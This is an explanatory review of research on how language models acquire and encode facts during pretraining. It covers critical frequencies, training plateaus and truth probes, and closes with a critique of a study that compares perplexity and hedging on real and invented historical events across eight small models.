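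This theory describes the best possible use of a model's capacity, but it doesn't explain how training reaches it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism based on interference between tasks. They trained simple networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 mathematical tasks. Even the narrow networks could represent all the tasks, but they failed on the rare ones, and ten times as much training did not help. Each batch of examples from a rare task briefly improved their performance on it, but the gain disappeared when training on common tasks resumed. The wide networks had already fitted the common tasks so well that further training on them caused only small adjustments, which left the gains on rare tasks largely intact.

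Huang and colleagues inserted new tasks into the ordinary training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. This pattern resembles the forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured between exposures to a fact, although Huang and colleagues studied tasks rather than facts.

Different presentations of the same fact can even compete with each other. In one experiment in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a small model trained on biographies of 15,000 invented people completed them with 83.8% accuracy. When the training data also presented these facts as questions and answers, accuracy on the biographies fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was nearly 100%.

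### How the critical frequency changes with size

Rearranging the condition for storing facts gives the lowest overall frequency at which a model of capacity $M$ should learn a fact:

$$f_{\text{critical}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups that appeared at very different rates. For each model, they defined the critical frequency as that of the most frequent group on which accuracy was below 80%. This frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave an $\alpha$ of 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19 times.

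The power law also roughly agrees with the Wikipedia experiment by Christoph and colleagues. It predicts that a model 1.7 times larger needs 54% as many exposures, and in the experiment such a model needed somewhat fewer than half as many.

For real facts, Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions based on Wikidata. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they substituted monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page. Each model's critical popularity was roughly the lowest number of page views above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, critical popularity generally fell along a straight line when they plotted it against model size on logarithmic scales, though the slope differed between families.

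The Wikipedia test supports a power law between size and popularity, but it doesn't show that individual facts have sharp thresholds. If a model's accuracy rose smoothly with popularity, the researchers would still record a threshold where it crossed 60%. Page views are also an uncertain guide to frequency in training text. The fit is loose too. When the researchers used a line fitted to 30 models to estimate the size of GPT-4o mini, they got 24 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 5 billion to 118 billion.

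### The plateau before facts are learned

Facts can also appear late in training when there is no competing text at all. Zucchet and colleagues trained a Transformer with 44 million parameters outside its token table on nothing but biographies of 64,000 invented people, and followed the loss on the words that state the facts. They found three phases:

1. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Its loss then matched that of their baseline, which has no information about individuals.
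2. The loss stayed at that level for a long stretch of training, and the model recalled almost nothing.
3. The loss began to fall again as the model learned which details belonged to which person.

The plateau's length in training steps grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the model left the plateau after a similar number of exposures per person at each population size. The three phases also appeared at other learning rates and batch sizes, in models with up to about 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network without attention layers.

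Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention. To learn from "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", the model has to connect "Shanghai" with the name. Early in training, it draws mostly on "is a native of", because those words narrow the answer down to a city. When it predicts the wrong city, the correction therefore mostly changes how it processes words that appear in everyone's biography, and does little to change how it processes the name.

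They tested this by transplanting attention patterns, the weights that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. They trained a reference model and saved copies along the way. Then they restarted training from the same initial parameters, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it entirely. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than untrained ones, which fits the idea that attention at first settles on the wrong words.

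Zucchet and colleagues shortened the plateau by making some people appear more often than others in the training data, with the person at rank $i$ appearing in proportion to $i^{-a}$. The plateau was shortest when $a$ was between 0.6 and 0.8. A few people who appear often are enough for the model to build the attention circuits, which then work for everyone else. But uneven data also slows the third phase, because the model takes longest to learn about the people who appear least.

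A two-stage schedule avoided much of this trade-off. Training first on a subset of people and then on all 128,000 gave 94.9% accuracy. A model trained for the same number of steps on only 83,000 people reached 97.7% on those people, equivalent to 63.3% accuracy across all 128,000.

The 83,000-person run gave each person only about 25 exposures. Gu and colleagues' larger model had 3,000 exposures per biography and recalled almost nothing, but its training data covered four times as many people and included competing web text. The two experiments show that an exposure count means little unless we also know what else is in the training data.

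A model trained on ordinary text probably builds its recall circuits early, from well-known people and places. When Chang and colleagues inserted new facts into partly trained OLMo models, they saw no plateau, and the probabilities of those facts rose after the first exposure. Models may still go through separate phases when they learn new kinds of tasks. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes three phases in how models learn to compare two entities. Changing the training data changed which phases appeared and when, and the same phases occurred in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

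### Overconfidence starts with the first facts

During the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues' model assigned each possible answer roughly the right probability for people who were not in its training data. Once it began to learn facts, it started to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers about these people. As a result, its loss on 16,000 of them rose above the baseline soon after the plateau.

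In the earlier example of 200 equally common cities, the baseline loss from ignoring the name was 5.30. A model that instead gives 50% to one arbitrary city for each stranger and divides the rest evenly has a higher average loss, 5.96.

The likely reason is that the model recalls facts by matching names to stored ones, and an unfamiliar name can partly match several. Training does not penalize this, because every name in the training data belongs to someone with stored details.

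Zucchet and colleagues also found that the model was less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had, so its probabilities still carried some information about whether it knew a person. They suggest that this gap in confidence might shrink as a model of fixed size stores facts about more people, because names would then be harder to tell apart, but they did not test this.

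### When truth becomes readable

Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models. Next-token training doesn't label anything as true, so it isn't obvious why a model would encode the difference. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that doing so helps the model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, "the Earth is flat" is a more likely continuation after "the moon landing was a hoax".

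The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each mentioned event happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak support, because an event counts as false if the article presents it as not having happened. "The bridge did not collapse" is a true sentence about such an event, so the count measures denials rather than false claims.

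The size of the benefit is easier to calculate in an artificial dataset. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts can check the first attribute and then decide how much to rely on memory for the second. With many possible attributes, the loss on the second one falls by up to

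$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The gain is 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are true, and 0.01 bits at 99.9%.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 512 subjects, with 99% of the examples true. Within about 1,000 training batches, it had memorized the facts and gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first attribute was false. A linear probe could not distinguish true examples from false ones until about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer after a false first attribute. A higher share of true examples delayed this second phase, and when all the examples were true, the fully trained model never developed a readable truth signal.

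The one-layer model relies on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each list of numbers to a fixed length. When an attribute matches its subject, their contributions to the list mostly cancel; otherwise, they remain and make the list longer. Suppose a true example gives (1, 0, 0), and false ones give (1, 1, −1) or (1, −1, 1). No weighted sum can separate them, because the true list lies exactly halfway between the false ones. Dividing each list by its length leaves the true one at (1, 0, 0) but reduces the first number in both false lists to 0.58. A probe can then classify them by checking whether the first number is above 0.8. Rescaling also makes the model more confident after a true statement, because it enlarges the shorter list's signal for the next answer.

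Small Transformers with two to nine layers showed the same two phases on English sentences about real facts, such as where people work. The researchers again paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. They trained on one type of fact at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single truth signal would cover several types.

They also tested Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text. The correct answer to a question was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Linear probes on the middle and late layers classified statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Moving the activations toward the "true" side usually raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. So the model's output depends on the signal the probes detect, or on something closely related to it.

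The best evidence on timing in a realistic model comes from copies of Pythia 6.9B saved during training. In the table, recall is the share of facts for which the correct token was the most probable. The probe predicts whether the preceding statements were true, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Training step | Recall | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
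| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues interpret this as a more gradual version of the two phases, but the two measures rose almost together. By step 20,000, recall had reached 75% of its final value, and the probe had made 77% of its eventual gain over guessing. They also found no sign that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia. Their one-layer model shows one way a truth signal can arise, but the sharp delay between learning facts and separating truth from falsehood may occur only with simple training data.

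A model may also learn what sounds plausible more than what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this with common misconceptions and with claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The prompt first gives examples that are obviously true or false. As pretraining continued, models switched back and forth between following truth and following what sounds true, instead of improving steadily.

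### Are the jumps an effect of scoring?

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities were absent in smaller models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness could come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the earlier example of Curie's home city. The same effect can occur when an answer has several tokens that must all be right. If a model's chance of getting each of five tokens right rises steadily from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3% to 33% to 77%.

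Gu and colleagues' exact-match test is open to this objection, since a birth date takes several tokens. But they found the same transition in validation loss, which would reflect even a small increase in the probability of the right answer. Their results for single attributes support this. At a 20% ratio, the 70-million-parameter model named the right field of study 1.12% of the time, compared with 1.00% for guessing. If it had partly learned these facts, it would have named the right field noticeably more often.

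*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also suggests that scoring explains only some of the jumps. It re-scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error measure. Performance still stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their initial parameters or the order of their data. Some models learned a skill while others of the same size did not, and the chance of learning it could change gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size could therefore see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

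Gu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once but repeated the mixing-ratio experiment three times. Accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points between runs at ratios from 30% to 45%, far too little to explain a rise from 0.4% to 58%. Their evidence is more limited for larger models. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model on only 2 billion tokens with 20,000 biographies, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only 1 billion tokens with 10,000 biographies.

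The point where these models begin to learn the biographies can therefore fairly be called a threshold, but accuracy then rose gradually between ratios of 25% and 45% rather than jumping.

Some apparent thresholds in model size may be thresholds in training time. Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on the number of parameters. Developers often train larger models on more text, so a larger model may recall facts that a smaller one can't only because its training continued past the plateau.

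### Why average knowledge still grows smoothly

Scores on general knowledge tests usually rise steadily with model size, with no threshold. Rotaru trained the Neurograf models on identical data, and at the last pretraining checkpoint they scored 42.2% on the Romanian quiz at 560 million parameters, 51.6% at 1.5 billion, 61.4% at 3.2 billion and 65.0% at 6 billion. Kandpal and colleagues (2023, cited by Li) found a similarly steady rise for rare facts, with accuracy in the BLOOM family increasing almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

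Sharp thresholds for individual facts can produce this kind of curve if the facts have different frequencies. Suppose a quiz covers facts whose frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across five orders of magnitude, from one mention per million documents to one in ten. With Gu and colleagues' exponent, a model ten times larger has a critical frequency 1.15 orders of magnitude lower, so it would learn another 1.15/5, or 23%, of the facts. The score would rise in a straight line by 23 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, even if each fact went directly from unknown to known. Gu and colleagues' biographies all appeared equally often, so they reached their threshold together.

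Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the same reasoning to language modelling as a whole. They assume that models learn separate pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with those that are useful most often. If those frequencies follow a power law, many sudden gains add up to the smooth fall in loss that researchers observe. When they tried to identify such pieces in real language models, the frequencies roughly matched their prediction, though they call this result tentative.

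A smooth average can result whether models learn each fact suddenly, at different thresholds, or each fact gradually becomes more probable. The curve in *Predictable Confabulations* is so gradual that raising the quality of references on a single topic from 0.1 to 0.9 would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters. But a topic includes both famous and rarely cited papers, so this curve can't show how suddenly a model learns any one reference.

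Gu and colleagues expect the same difficulty with a source like Wikipedia, which mixes simple and complex facts of very different frequencies. They also point out that developers who test training data on a small model before using it for a large one may discard useful data. A small model below the threshold for a specialized dataset will gain nothing from it, even if the larger model would have learned a great deal.

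## Real and invented history in eight small models

Gu and colleagues trained on invented biographies, so they could control how often each fact appeared, but they didn't look at expressed uncertainty. Chen and colleagues used real history and measured both encoding and hedging in the same models. They trained the Classical Chinese model, which has 318.5 million parameters, and compared it with seven base models that others had released. Four are English models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, with 124 million to 1.56 billion parameters, and three are Japanese models from the company rinna, with 110 million to 1.3 billion.

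The researchers conclude that small models encode historical facts, and encode them better as model size increases, but never learn to express doubt when they lack the facts. The evidence that encoding improves with size is fairly good for GPT-2 and weaker for the Japanese models, where the researchers see a size threshold. The evidence about expressing doubt is weaker still.

### The three lists of events

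For the encoding test, Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts of each kind (real, fabricated and semi-fabricated) in Classical Chinese, covering the Zhou dynasty to the Qing. They wrote another 30 of each kind in English and 30 in Japanese.

One real English prompt describes the American colonies declaring independence in 1776. In a fabricated one, Napoleon wins at Waterloo and retires to a vineyard. In a semi-fabricated one, Neil Armstrong walks on the Moon and discovers ruins there. In a real Japanese prompt, the warlord Oda Nobunaga dies in the Honnō-ji incident of 1582. In a fabricated one, the Great Buddha of Tōdai-ji gets up and walks around Nara, and in a semi-fabricated one, somebody finds a mechanical heart in Nobunaga's body.

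The table gives rough translations of some of the Chinese prompts, with the Chinese model's perplexity on each.

| Prompt | Kind | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Second year of Yuanshou: Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | Real | 9.7 |
| Fourth year of Zhenguan: the emperor orders Li Jing to attack the Turks | Real | 27.1 |
| Third year of Jiayou: a star falls on the capital and turns into a giant | Fabricated | 21.7 |
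| Zhuge Liang conquers Chang'an and finds a heavenly book in the palace | Fabricated | 72.9 |
| First year of Yuanfeng: the emperor sacrifices at Mount Tai and a phoenix lands on the altar | Semi-fabricated | 19.9 |
| Third year of Yongle: Zheng He sails west and brings the emperor a telescope | Semi-fabricated | 41.8 |
| Third year of Yongle: Zheng He sails west and brings back the art of flying | Semi-fabricated | 133.7 |

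### Perplexity in each model

The next table shows the mean perplexity on each list. The ratios divide the fabricated and semi-fabricated means by the real one.

| Model | Parameters | Real | Fabricated | Semi-fabricated | Fabricated / real | Semi-fabricated / real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 | 2.39 | 4.24 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 26.6 | 45.1 | 68.2 | 1.70 | 2.57 |
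| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 16.4 | 34.4 | 53.2 | 2.09 | 3.24 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 12.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 | 2.47 | 3.78 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 | 2.51 | 3.87 |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 122.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 1.57 | 1.71 |

In the Chinese model and all four GPT-2 models, the differences in perplexity between real and invented events are far too large to be chance. In the two smaller Japanese models, real events have higher perplexity than invented ones, though not significantly. In the largest Japanese model, real events have lower perplexity, as expected, with a p-value of 0.027 for the comparison with fabricated events and 0.020 for semi-fabricated ones. A simple correction for the table's sixteen comparisons would require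 a p-value below about 0.003. The GPT-2 and Chinese results would meet that threshold, but neither result for the largest Japanese model would.

Chen and colleagues ran the Chinese test with 3, then 15, then 92 prompts per list. The ratio of fabricated to real rose from 1.50 to 2.05 to 2.39, while the order of the three means stayed the same. They reasonably take the stable order as a sign of robustness. But the model was the same each time, so the rise in the ratio came entirely from the choice of prompts. The 2.39 figure therefore applies to this model on these 92 pairs of prompts, and there is no reason to expect the same figure from another set.

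The perplexities of the two lists also overlap a good deal. The standard deviation is 26.3 for the real prompts and 52.5 for the fabricated ones. With those spreads, a randomly chosen fabricated prompt would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about four times out of five.

Here, style affects the model's perplexity more than truth does. Its mean perplexity was 229 on a separate set of general Classical Chinese prompts, but 29 on the nine historical prompts in the smallest version of the test, even though six of those nine describe things that never happened. Dynastic histories follow strict conventions, so a sentence that follows them is easy to predict even if it is false.

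### What the lists differ in besides truth

The researchers conclude from their corpus search that the model combines learned facts about people, dates and places rather than reproducing sentences. But parts of the real prompts are common in the corpus, while parts of the invented ones never occur. The prompt about Huo Qubing's march from Longxi, which contains one of the common phrases, has the lowest perplexity of the seven above.

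In one sense, a model that assigns a high probability to "Longxi" after "Huo Qubing marched from" has encoded a fact about him. But a common date also lowers the perplexity, whether or not the event happened. Nobody can search GPT-2's training text in the same way, because OpenAI has not released it.

Many of the invented events are also absurd, so a model could give them a low probability without knowing any history. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested five pretrained models, including GPT-2, on 1,215 pairs of closely matched sentences. The models almost always gave a possible event ("The teacher bought the laptop") a higher probability than an impossible one ("The laptop bought the teacher"). They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy"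 and "The boy tutored the nanny".

By that standard, a printing press that prints in every language at once is an easy case. A Han general marching from the wrong town would be a hard case and much better evidence of historical knowledge. The English and Japanese lists seem to contain mostly easy cases. The published examples include faster-than-light flight in 1903, a library under the Moon's surface and samurai with a time machine.

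Absurd events don't always have high perplexities, though. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one had a word related to its context and the possible one did not. In one pair, a car is given a parking ticket "by the brake" (impossible) or "by the explorer" (possible). Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. Larger models also had this problem, and smaller ones often did better.

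This may be why the phoenix at Mount Tai has a lower perplexity than Li Jing's real campaign. A phoenix is a standard good omen in the histories, so it fits an imperial sacrifice. Cameras are similarly related to pictures, and GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of 10.7 on a prompt in which Leonardo paints the Mona Lisa with a secretly invented camera, close to its average of 10.2 for real events.

Relatedness could also explain why semi-fabricated events have the highest perplexity in six of the eight models. Many of these prompts switch topic halfway, for instance from an examination to flying, which would be surprising whoever the person was. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that a familiar person in a real event creates an expectation that the invented action then breaks, which would require the model to have learned what this person did.

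The two Zheng He prompts show how much the invented action affects perplexity. Both are false and share an opening, but the one about flying has 3.2 times the perplexity of the one about a telescope. For comparison, the perplexity ratio between the full semi-fabricated and real lists is 4.24.

A stronger test would use the same words in both lists, as in the earlier example of London and Skopje. For example, Li Jing defeated the Eastern Turks in the fourth year of Zhenguan and the Tuyuhun, a people to the west, in the ninth. Pairing each enemy with each date gives two true sentences and two false ones, none of them absurd.

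### Is there a size threshold in the Japanese models?

Chen and colleagues interpret the Japanese results as evidence of a size threshold. In their view, models with 110 million and 336 million parameters are too small to encode which people and events go together, while 1.3 billion parameters are enough.

The other models in the study make this doubtful. GPT-2 Small has only slightly more parameters than the smallest Japanese model, but its ratio is 1.70, compared with 0.55 for the Japanese model. At around 330 million parameters, the ratios are 0.78 in Japanese, 2.09 in English and 2.39 in Classical Chinese. Storage capacity is not the obstacle either, since even at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 110 million parameters has room for millions of facts. Competition with other text could still keep it from learning these.

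A model that knew no Japanese history should have a ratio of about 1 if the lists were well matched. A ratio of 0.55 means that the real prompts were harder for some reason other than truth. Length is one candidate, since short prompts tend to have higher perplexities. In the published examples, the real Japanese prompts average about 27 characters, the fabricated ones about 32 and the semi-fabricated ones nearly 40. (The invented prompts also tend to be longer in the English and Chinese examples, so the ratios there might be higher if the lengths matched.)

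A few extreme prompts could also explain the gap between 251.8 and 138.3, which is large but was not significant with 30 prompts per list. If the researchers used the same kind of test as for the Chinese model, the standard deviation of perplexity must have been more than 200 in at least one list. One real prompt with a perplexity of 3,000 would add 100 to its list's mean. The median for each list would show whether a few prompts caused the gap.

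The size at which the ratio crosses 1 depends on the prompts. Suppose the wording alone gives these lists a ratio of 0.55 at every size. Dividing the measured ratios by 0.55 gives 1.00, 1.41 and 2.86 for the three Japanese models. The middle model now shows some progress too, and no ratio is below 1, so there is no crossing to explain. These corrected figures are only an illustration, because the wording effect probably varies with size, but they show that the apparent threshold could disappear with better prompts.

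Comparing how fast perplexity falls on each list as the models grow is a better use of the data, because it removes any fixed difference in difficulty between the lists.

| Family | Fall on real events | Fall on fabricated events | Fall on semi-fabricated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million to 1.56 billion parameters | 62% | 43% | 42% |
| rinna, 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 85% | 56% | 51% |

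In both families, real events became predictable faster than invented ones as model size increased. For the Japanese models, this could be partly because the real prompts started out much harder, which left more room for improvement. That can't explain the English results, because the real prompts were already the easiest for the smallest GPT-2 model. The GPT-2 results are therefore the best evidence in the study that larger models encode more history. But a larger model may just be better at predicting common phrases, such as "the first person to walk on the Moon", while an absurd event stays hard to predict however much history the model encodes.

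GPT-2's ratio rose from 1.70 to 2.47 between 124 million and 774 million parameters, but doubling the size from there raised it only to 2.51. The English test uses some of the best-known events in history, so the 774-million-parameter model may already have learned most of them. A test with obscure events might show a larger difference between the two biggest GPT-2 models.

### How rinna trained its models

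The three Japanese models differ in more than size. The table combines Chen and colleagues' perplexities with training details from rinna's *japanese-pretrained-models* (2021) and average scores on eight Japanese language tests from Sawada, Zhao and colleagues' *Release of Pre-Trained Models for the Japanese Language* (2024).

| Parameters | Passes through the training data | Perplexity on held-out text | Perplexity on real events | Average test score |
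|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 3 | 21 | 251.8 | 27.3 |
| 336 million | 4 | 18 | 122.0 | 28.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 10 or more | 13.9 | 38.9 | 32.2 |

The largest model made at least three times as many passes as the smallest, so it was exposed to each fact in their shared text at least three times as often. It also had more text. Zhao and Sawada report in *japanese-gpt2-medium* that the 336-million-parameter model trained on Japanese Wikipedia and CC-100, a large collection of web pages. For the largest model, Zhao and Sawada (2022) list a further web collection, Japanese C4, in *japanese-gpt-1b*, but Chen and colleagues mention only Wikipedia and CC-100.

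So the jump from 0.78 to 1.57 may come from more parameters, more repetition, more text or all of these. A copy of the largest model saved after four passes would have helped separate these causes, although it would still have been trained on the extra text.

The largest model also splits text into tokens differently, which can change its perplexities. rinna built the middle model's vocabulary from Wikipedia, and the largest model's from a selection of its training data, with emojis and symbols added. Taking a ratio within each model removes only some of this effect, since different vocabularies may suit different prompts.

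The other measures in the table improve more gradually. Perplexity on held-out text fell by about a third from the smallest model to the largest, and the test scores rose by 5 points. These tests mostly measure reading and reasoning, so they can't rule out a threshold for facts, but they show that training choices can matter as much as size. Sawada and colleagues list a second model with 110 million parameters, which uses a newer design called GPT-NeoX. It scored 30.1, higher than the GPT-2-style model three times its size.

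GPT-2 allows a much cleaner comparison because all four models share a vocabulary and a training corpus. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* describes the corpus as 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with every Wikipedia page removed. But OpenAI did not disclose how long it trained the models, so even in this family the larger ones may have processed more text.

### The change during training

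The study's only direct evidence on the amount of training comes from seven saved copies of the Chinese model. Between step 2,500 and step 13,000, the ratio of fabricated to real rose steadily from 1.21 to 1.50. At the earlier step, the model had processed about 0.65 billion tokens, or less than half the corpus. At the later one, it had made about 2.2 passes. (Training continued to step 15,000, but the copy from step 13,000 predicted held-out text best.)

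If the model were learning facts, one would expect a steady rise like this, and it resembles the gradual improvement in Pythia's recall. But Chen and colleagues measured the trend on only three prompts per list, one for each of three dynasties. In the last of the seven copies, the difference between real and fabricated events had a p-value of 0.27, so it could easily be chance.

Of the three pairs, the Tang dynasty pair had a higher published perplexity for the real event (27.1) than for the fabricated one (23.9). The fabricated Han dynasty prompt, in which the envoy Zhang Qian returns from India with the art of flying, scored 38.0. If the real Han prompt is the one about Huo Qubing, which scored 9.7, the means imply that the third pair scored about 19.3 and 21.8.

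Nearly all of the difference then comes from the Han pair. Without it, the ratio would be 0.98. The rise during training may mostly reflect the model learning one common phrase about Huo Qubing. Running all 92 prompts per list on the same seven copies would settle this and take very little computing.

### What the models generated

The study's supplement includes continuations of many of the prompts. The Chinese model's continuation of the sentence in which Zheng He brings back the art of flying shows no sign of doubt. It describes a successful test in the imperial garden and a delighted emperor who rewards Zheng He and orders ten flying boats to patrol the seas.

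Some continuations of false prompts contain correct facts. Given a prompt in which Alexander Graham Bell had invented a device to read people's thoughts, GPT-2 XL continued with "called the telephone". Given one in which Napoleon had won at Waterloo and retired to a vineyard, it gave the correct year of his death, 1821. In both cases the model had evidently encoded something about the person and produced a correct fact despite the invented premise, but it didn't use that fact to reject the premise.

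True prompts often led to false continuations. The sentence about Armstrong's Moon walk has a perplexity of only 5.7, but GPT-2 XL continued it by dating the first space shuttle mission to 1972, nine years too early. After the sentence about American independence, it confused the Constitution with the Bill of Rights. Low perplexity on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will continue it accurately.

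### How often the models hedged

Chen and colleagues tested hedging with two sets of questions, one on familiar subjects that the training text covered and one on unfamiliar subjects. For the Chinese model, the unfamiliar subjects included the internet, mobile phones and Bitcoin. The researchers counted the continuations that contained a listed expression of doubt. A model that could express its lack of knowledge should hedge more on the unfamiliar questions, but none of the eight models hedged significantly more.

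| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Hedges in 8.3% of continuations of familiar questions and 3.5% of unfamiliar ones |
| GPT-2, all four sizes | No significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions |
| rinna, all three sizes | Hedges in at most 0.7% of continuations in either set |

The Chinese figures are averages over the seven saved copies. On unfamiliar questions, the rate varied between about 2% and 8% during training, with no upward trend.

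Chen and colleagues call the Chinese result a "humility paradox". They trace it to the courtly formulas in which a minister professes ignorance before giving a detailed answer. A familiar question resembles the exchanges that contain these formulas, so the model reproduces them. Nothing in the corpus resembles a question about Bitcoin, and the model answered one with a passage about the ritual jades of Zhou dynasty nobles.

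This explanation is plausible, but the model may instead have hedged less on unfamiliar questions because it often failed to answer them. It continued "What is the internet?" with what reads like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing and naval trials, and such a passage would not include a formula of humility. If every continuation of a familiar question was an answer, but only about 42% of the continuations of unfamiliar questions were, then the model hedged equally often per answer on both. Counting hedges only among real answers would distinguish the two explanations.

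The difference may also be due to chance. The test that gave its p-value of 0.023 treats the seven copies as independent measurements, but they come from a single training run, and each copy inherits most of its parameter values from the one before. If the seven were equivalent to only three independent measurements, the same average difference would have a p-value of about 0.19. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the effect suggestive.

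Across the eight models, each condition had only five to twenty questions. Sampling each question 30 to 50 times gives a precise rate for that question but doesn't show how the model would respond to others. In the Japanese test, each condition had 150 samples, so a rate of 0.7% means one hedged answer. Even if those samples were independent, a model that never hedged in 150 samples could have a true rate of up to about 2%. A Japanese model could therefore hedge several times as often on unfamiliar questions without this test detecting it.

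The count also depends on which phrases the researchers list as hedges. Their Classical Chinese list includes "some say", which attributes a claim to others. Japanese has many common sentence endings that work similarly. At least five of the largest rinna model's 20 published continuations of invented or absurd prompts use one, such as *sō desu* ("I hear that") or *to sarete imasu* ("is held to be"), while none of its four continuations of prompts about real events does.

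One of these, a sentence about Oda Nobunaga using mobile phones to command his troops, ends in *to iu* ("it is said that"). Chen and colleagues omit this ending when they quote the sentence as an example of the model's authoritative tone. If their Japanese keywords had covered such endings, a rate below 1% would be surprising.

The model may not have been expressing uncertainty, since several of the invented prompts sound like legends, and a writer would naturally continue a legend with "it is said". Four continuations of real events are also far too few for a comparison. But Japanese models may hedge a good deal more than the keyword count suggests, and nobody has checked whether they hedge more often for events that never happened.

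### Whether the training text determines the hedging

Chen and colleagues conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges. They attribute the Japanese models' low rates to the encyclopedic tone of Wikipedia, which rinna used and OpenAI did not. But rinna also trained its models on web pages, and one of the published continuations reads like a blog post about the writer's own phone.

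The conclusion may well be right, since a base model has no other source of hedges. But the comparison doesn't establish it, because the researchers never changed the amount of hedging in a corpus. They could remove the courtly formulas from the Classical Chinese text and train a second model. If the humility paradox disappeared, the formulas would be the likely cause. A more interesting experiment would add passages in which people say they don't know only when they lack an answer, then test whether the model does the same on subjects the passages don't mention.

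Such experiments would take little computing time. Training the Chinese model took 10.1 hours on one graphics card, so ten runs would take about four days. Some runs could also use smaller models, or part of the corpus, to measure the effects of size and data separately. Others could repeat the original run with a new random seed, since all the Chinese results come from a single seed.

Comparing these eight models can't separate these effects. The Chinese model has a higher ratio than the slightly larger GPT-2 Medium. This could be because the Chinese corpus concentrates on history, because the Chinese prompts are easier to tell apart, or because ratios vary by language or tokenizer. No two families share a language, a corpus or a set of prompts, so a difference between families can't be attributed to any one of these factors. GPT-2 is the only family whose models come close to differing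 only in size.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the ability to say "I don't know" requires explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. All eight models are base models, so the study can't compare them with models that had such training. These models, which have at most 1.56 billion parameters, didn't hedge noticeably more on unfamiliar questions. A larger base model, or one whose training text more often connects doubt with missing knowledge, might behave differently.

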